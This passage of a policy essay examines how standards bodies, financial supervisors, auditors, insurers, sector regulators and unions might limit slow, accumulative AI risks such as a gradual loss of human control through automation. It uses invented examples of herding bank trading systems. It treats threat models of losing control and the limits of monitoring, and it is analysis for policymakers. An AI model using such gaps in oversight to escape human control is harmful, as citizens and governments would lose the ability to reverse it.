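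Cheating was also detectable. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. By contrast, no instrument can measure from a distance how much influence citizens have over their government.

Everyone needs the ozone layer, including presidents and company directors, but some of those leaders might benefit from a world in which other people mattered less.

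Climate change is probably the closer comparison for most uses of AI, because the whole economy depends on fossil fuels, as it does on office work. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

A narrower agreement might have better prospects. Fully automated police forces and armies would be identifiable products with few buyers, and people can already do the same work. A group of countries could refuse to sell such systems, or the chips inside them, to any government that didn't keep people in command, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members. But the governments that had to sign this treaty would also be the buyers, unlike the households and factories that bought CFCs.

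## What standards bodies, sector regulators and auditors could do

Some rules come from outside legislatures and treaties. Standards bodies write technical and management requirements, sector regulators license banks and airlines, and auditors and insurers inspect firms from outside. Claim (5), that existing bodies could and would change the conditions for everyone, might be true of some of these institutions even where governments hesitate. Each would need an action that substantially lowers the risk, the knowledge to choose it and the authority to take it.

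### How a standard gains force

National standards bodies write the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They send experts to a committee that drafts the text, and then the national bodies vote on it. Many of the experts work for companies with an interest in the result. A standard passes if two thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The whole process usually takes about three years.

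In December 2023, ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. An organisation that follows it must decide who is responsible for its AI systems, assess their risks and their effects on individuals and society, and correct what goes wrong. It can then pay an auditor to certify that it does these things. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

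ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but a standard gains force when somebody attaches consequences to it, such as when a customer writes it into a contract or a court uses it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance and left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. But under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's companion guide to generative AI.

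The EU gives standards more force than that. Once the European Commission accepts a standard for the AI Act and publishes a reference to it, regulators must presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the Act it covers. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. They couldn't adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, because it mostly helps an organisation protect its own goals, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights.

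The two bodies missed their deadline of April 2025. That October they shortened their procedures so that they could publish a standard after one successful vote instead of two, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Companies' duties for "high-risk" AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but companies did not yet know what the standards would require. Partly because the standards were late, an EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

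### Can a rule for one firm limit a harm from many?

NIST's framework lists damage to democratic participation and to the global financial system among the harms an organisation should consider, but each organisation considers only its own AI systems. If an employer in the invented country followed ISO/IEC 42001 and assessed how replacing her staff would affect society, she would again find that it cut the government's revenue by 0.06%. The other 999 employers could all pass the same assessment.

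Rules for single products can still limit a harm that appears only in the total. One car's exhaust hurts hardly anyone, but limits on every new car have made the air in many cities much cleaner. Such limits work because the pollution adds up, and regulators can measure the total and work out roughly how much each car may emit. The invented country could similarly keep at least 30 of its original 60 units of wage tax by requiring each employer to keep people in at least half of the work they did at the start, at the same pay. Each employer's staff would then contribute at least 0.03 units, and the staff of all thousand employers at least 30.

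The arithmetic is easy, but a legislature would have to decide that 30 units was enough. A committee of technical experts doesn't know where the danger begins and has no right to decide how much economic influence citizens should keep. Employers would fight the rule because it would cost them so much.

Standards writers might do better to require that automation be reversible. A loss of control is existential only if it is permanent, so such a standard would address the worst part of the risk even if nobody knew how much automation was safe. EU law comes close to this. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to have an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical function. A bank can comply by planning to switch to another supplier's AI, but a stricter standard could require it to run that function without AI for one day each year.

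A bank would pass that test by keeping a few dozen people who knew the work. This would preserve skills that might otherwise disappear and leave the bank able to choose whether to keep using AI, but it wouldn't save most of the jobs, or the taxes and bargaining power that come with them.

### Ten banks and one trigger

Financial supervisors have long experience of harms that no single firm causes. Before the 2008 crisis, they mostly checked whether each bank was sound, which economists call microprudential supervision. Many countries have since also made an authority responsible for macroprudential supervision, which means checking whether banks that look sound individually could together bring down the financial system.

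An invented example shows why the two can give different answers. Ten banks each own 100 bonds worth 1 unit apiece, bought with 92 units of borrowed money and 8 units of the bank's own capital. Each bank's supervisor requires it to have at least 2 units of capital left after a shock. Each bank uses an AI system that sells half its bonds once the price has fallen far enough. Each bank's sale lowers the price by a further 0.8% of its original level, and all the sales go through at the final price.

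Bad news now lowers the price by 2%. If one bank's system then sells, the price falls by 2.8% in total. Every bank loses 2.8 units and has 5.2 left, comfortably above the limit. A supervisor who tests the banks one at a time would get this result for each and pass all ten.

But the banks don't sell one at a time. Suppose some of the systems sell after a 2% fall and the rest after a 6% fall.

| Banks that sell after a 2% fall | Total fall in price | Capital left at each bank |
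|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 10% | −2 |
| 10 | 10% | −2 |

With four early sellers, every bank still meets its limit. A fifth seller increases the fall to 6%, the remaining five systems sell too, and all ten banks owe more than they own. Every system did what its bank wanted, and each bank would have been right to sell if it had been the only seller.

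A macroprudential supervisor who knew all ten triggers could prevent this. She could allow at most four banks to share the lower trigger, or require each bank to start with 12 units of capital instead of 8, which would leave it with 2 after the full fall. She could also halt trading once the price had fallen by 5%, before the second group of systems began to sell. A body that can see the whole system and has legal power over the firms in it can therefore reduce a risk that no single firm can remove.

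### What financial supervisors know about AI

Financial supervisors don't yet have the information that the supervisor in the example had. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and published the results in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on whether firms use AI, but only a few looked for signs that AI was making firms buy and sell together. Fewer than half gathered data every year, and none gathered it more often.

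The authorities also lacked agreed definitions. If two banks buy the same model and adjust it, one may report a "third-party" model and the other an "internally developed" one. A supervisor who read both reports might expect the banks to behave differently in a crisis, even though the same event could trigger both models.

The Bank of England has gone further than most. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused it of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She wrote that the Bank was working with other countries to simulate AI trading agents and learn when they might "herd", or all act alike, and make a crisis worse. The work might also show how to write public aims into the goals that firms give their agents. That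 would be a change to the design of AI systems, which can't help according to premise (4a). But only someone who had studied the whole market would know which change to ask for.

Computer Weekly reports that the Bank's partners are Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, and that they are considering a market-wide halt to trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. In April, Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. By June she sounded more worried, and in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum, she urged central banks to adapt fast. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous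 agents", and reports her view that expecting a person to approve everything an agent does was unrealistic.

Supervisors' powers can also go unused. British authorities can oversee a technology supplier whose failure would endanger the financial system, but only after the Treasury has designated it as a "critical third party". The Treasury had designated no suppliers when Breeden wrote, more than a year after the rules were ready. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained of "apparent inertia" at the Treasury, while a minister expected the first decisions by the end of the year.

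At the international level, the FSB can only advise. In June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) summarises. The practices cover how a financial institution should govern AI and manage it from development to use. All ten banks in the example could follow such advice and still fail together.

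In August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20 finance ministers. He warned that the most advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks, and asked authorities to support the safe release of models (*FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets this as an attempt to move safety controls from banks back to AI developers. That makes sense for cyberattacks, since a developer can test a model for hacking skills before release. It wouldn't help with the ten banks, because their systems had no dangerous skill for a developer to find.

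Even a supervisor with perfect data would have a narrower job than protecting human control. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the main duty of its Financial Policy Committee as finding and reducing systemic risks to keep the UK financial system resilient. The committee would fulfil that duty if British banks never had another crisis, even if they had replaced all their staff with AI.

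### Monitors for every sector

Kasirzadeh wants to extend this kind of supervision beyond finance. She proposes a network of oversight bodies for the accumulative risks she describes. Each body would watch one sector and share its data with the others. Like financial regulators, they would try to detect when many small disruptions together were approaching a critical threshold. A central body would separately oversee the development of the most advanced AI.

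Kasirzadeh is right that somebody has to combine the data. A labour ministry might see wages fall slightly, an electoral commission might see slightly more distrust, and a court service might see slightly fewer human judges. Each could reasonably regard its own figure as normal. She calls this the "risk fragmentation problem", in which experts on different kinds of harm use different methods and nobody watches for risks that fall between their fields.

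The bank example shows how hard the monitors' job would be. Each of the first four early sellers reduces every bank's capital by 0.8 units, but a fifth causes every bank to fail. A monitor who had seen only the first four would expect the fifth to leave each bank with 2 units, exactly enough to satisfy the supervisor. To predict the failures, the monitor would need to know about the second trigger, which had never yet gone off.

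Bank supervisors also have a common unit of measurement and a clear threshold for failure. A loss on bonds and a loss on mortgages both reduce capital, and a bank whose capital reaches zero is insolvent. For slow AI risks, there is no agreed way to add a fall in wages to a decline in trust, and no known level at which the combined harm becomes irreversible. Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to other work and calls the search for early-warning signals an open question.

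Researchers have made little progress on this even for more sudden dangers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It found no consensus on the best methods, although the EU's code of practice asks companies to use "state of the art" ones. Most thresholds in use are verbal, such as whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Two inspectors could disagree about whether a model had crossed such a threshold, and neither could prove the other wrong.

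Models of interacting risks also get complicated quickly as quantities are added. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities have ten pairs that might influence each other, while ten quantities have 45. Modellers often assume that the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified. A standard Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, can't directly represent a loop, such as a falling price causing sales that lower the price again. Kasirzadeh suggests simulations built for such loops, but someone would still have to supply the numbers to run them.

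No one can yet check such a model against real events either. Insurers can compare their flood predictions with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and the models exist to help people avoid them. Jackson and colleagues leave labour displacement out of their study, so the experts in it weren't trying to solve the problem that Kasirzadeh's monitors would face.

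That problem may be easier in one respect, because statisticians can measure wages, staffing and court decisions every few months, whereas a terrorist attack using AI may happen once or never. A model that predicted next year's wage tax badly would soon lose credibility. But a monitor could become good at predicting wages without learning when citizens would become unable to reverse the change.

The network might be worth building even without a threshold. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can give very different estimates of harm and still agree on which precaution would help most. If keeping human judges reduced harm most in several models, for example, a government could adopt that precaution without knowing how close the danger was. But the monitors would have no power over courts or employers unless a legislature granted it.

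### What an audit of a developer would find

American states have begun to write laws about AI audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most capable models to undergo safety audits. Under California's SB 813, state-approved private organisations would check AI systems against safety standards. An early version of the bill would have let a developer use its certificate as a defence against lawsuits for injury or damage. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would provide a way to report their misconduct.

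Rules for auditors make sense because auditors are usually paid by the firms they inspect. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year, and Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

But an honest and skilful auditor could inspect every leading AI company without noticing a slow loss of control. She would check whether each company had tested its models, secured its files and followed its published safety plan. A company that had done these things would pass, however many firms were using its models to replace people. Similarly, an auditor who visited each of the ten banks would confirm that each met its own limit.

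A broader audit could tell her more. AI companies hold data on what their customers do, as Anthropic's Economic Index shows, and a law could make auditors report how much work customers hand over and how often they check the results. If one auditor saw all the leading companies' figures, or every auditor sent them to one public office, that auditor or office could see most of the market, which nobody can do now. Open-weight models would still be missing, because their makers can't see who runs them.

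Such audits would provide information but no means of acting on it. An auditor can refuse to certify a company that breaks a rule, but has no grounds to refuse if no rule limits the replacement of people.

### What insurers would reward

Insurers have an advantage over auditors who examine developers because they deal directly with the firms that adopt AI. A hospital that can't insure an AI diagnosis may keep its radiologist. Fire insurers used this kind of influence in the 1890s, when they backed a laboratory in Chicago that tested electrical equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on many American appliances.

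Insurers also have a financial reason to worry about everyone using the same model. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs £1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all the firms use one model and fail together, it will usually pay nothing, but about one year in a hundred it will owe £1 billion. An insurer that noticed this might charge less to firms that used different models, or refuse to cover AI at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced clauses that let American insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover.

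This could slow adoption, but only while AI is unreliable or its failures are hard to price. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared Waymo's self-driving cars with human drivers over about 25 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Insurers who believe such figures will eventually charge more to cover a human driver than a machine. The lower premiums would give firms a financial incentive to replace people, and they would be justified because fewer people would be hurt.

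Insurance also requires somebody to claim for a loss, such as a patient who sues over a missed tumour. No policy pays out when citizens matter a little less to their government.

### Safety staff where people use AI

Older industries whose products can kill people don't rely on the manufacturer alone for safety. Airlines have their own safety departments, even though Boeing and Airbus employ thousands of engineers. In 2011, American banking regulators told banks to manage the risk that a financial model is wrong or misused, even if they had bought it from someone else. The regulators wanted people who understood the model, and whose bonuses didn't depend on it, to challenge it.

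The case for doing the same with AI is that a developer can't see what happens on a ward or in a benefits office. It doesn't know whether nurses have stopped checking doses, or whether an official who is supposed to review each claim approves 2,000 a day. A safety officer in the building could find out in a week. She could also act on it, for example by scheduling sessions without AI to preserve clinicians' ability to detect tumours, which some appear to lose. Some safety research has to happen at the AI companies because it requires access to a model's inner workings, but much of the work on adoption can't be done there.

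Her position has weaknesses too. Her employer bought the AI to save money, and she would usually assess the danger to the employer and its customers rather than to the country. If she does her job well, the hospital will also have less reason to hesitate before its next AI purchase.

A sector regulator can spread good practice much further. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that constant use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. American airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, so no airline can gain an advantage by dropping one. Manufacturers have proposed letting a single pilot fly during the cruise, but the European regulator concluded in 2025 that nobody had shown this would be as safe as flying with two.

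Aviation regulators therefore pass all three tests, at least for the people in the cockpit. They can keep humans in a job throughout an industry, they know a great deal about what happens when automation fails, and they can ground an airline that disobeys. Among the institutions in this group, they provide the most support for claim (5). But they keep two pilots because two are safer. If an automatic system proved safer than any crew, their mandate would give them reason to remove the pilots. Regulators of medicine or road transport would be in the same position.

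### Resilience

Because all these institutions may miss something, some researchers also want to prepare society for failures. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, discusses resilience, which is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from AI. Its examples include protecting critical infrastructure, detecting AI-generated content and preparing institutions to respond to new threats. The report acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well many such measures work. Goemans and colleagues recommend building resilience alongside rules for companies and AI agents, since the harm from wide deployment depends partly on how well society copes.

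Resilience to shocks would help in Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which a blackout sets off the collapse. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe may involve no shock, so the useful kind of resilience there is the ability to change course.

The Netherlands has shown on a small scale that a country can go back to manual methods. Most Dutch voters once used voting machines. In 2006 campaigners demonstrated on television how to tamper with one, and within two years the country had returned to paper ballots and red pencils. It could do so because paper elections are simple, many people remembered them, and no company or ministry depended on the machines for its survival. A country whose tax office had been automated for 30 years might have none of those advantages. A policy on slow, systemic risks would most need evidence of how long such a country could wait before it was unable to go back,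 which nobody has tested.

### A say for the people doing the work

Unions and professional bodies can influence AI adoption before it happens. In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in 2025 that forbids fully automated terminals. Because the contract covers ports that compete with one another, none of them can undercut the others by automating completely. Professional bodies in medicine and law can similarly set conditions for a whole occupation through licences and codes of conduct.

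These groups know the work well and have a strong reason to act. They also have a reason to protect their members from changes that would benefit everybody else. Most office workers in the United States have no union. The groups' authority lasts only as long as employers need their members. The dockworkers' contract runs until September 2030, when the union must win the same terms again, possibly from employers who need its members less.
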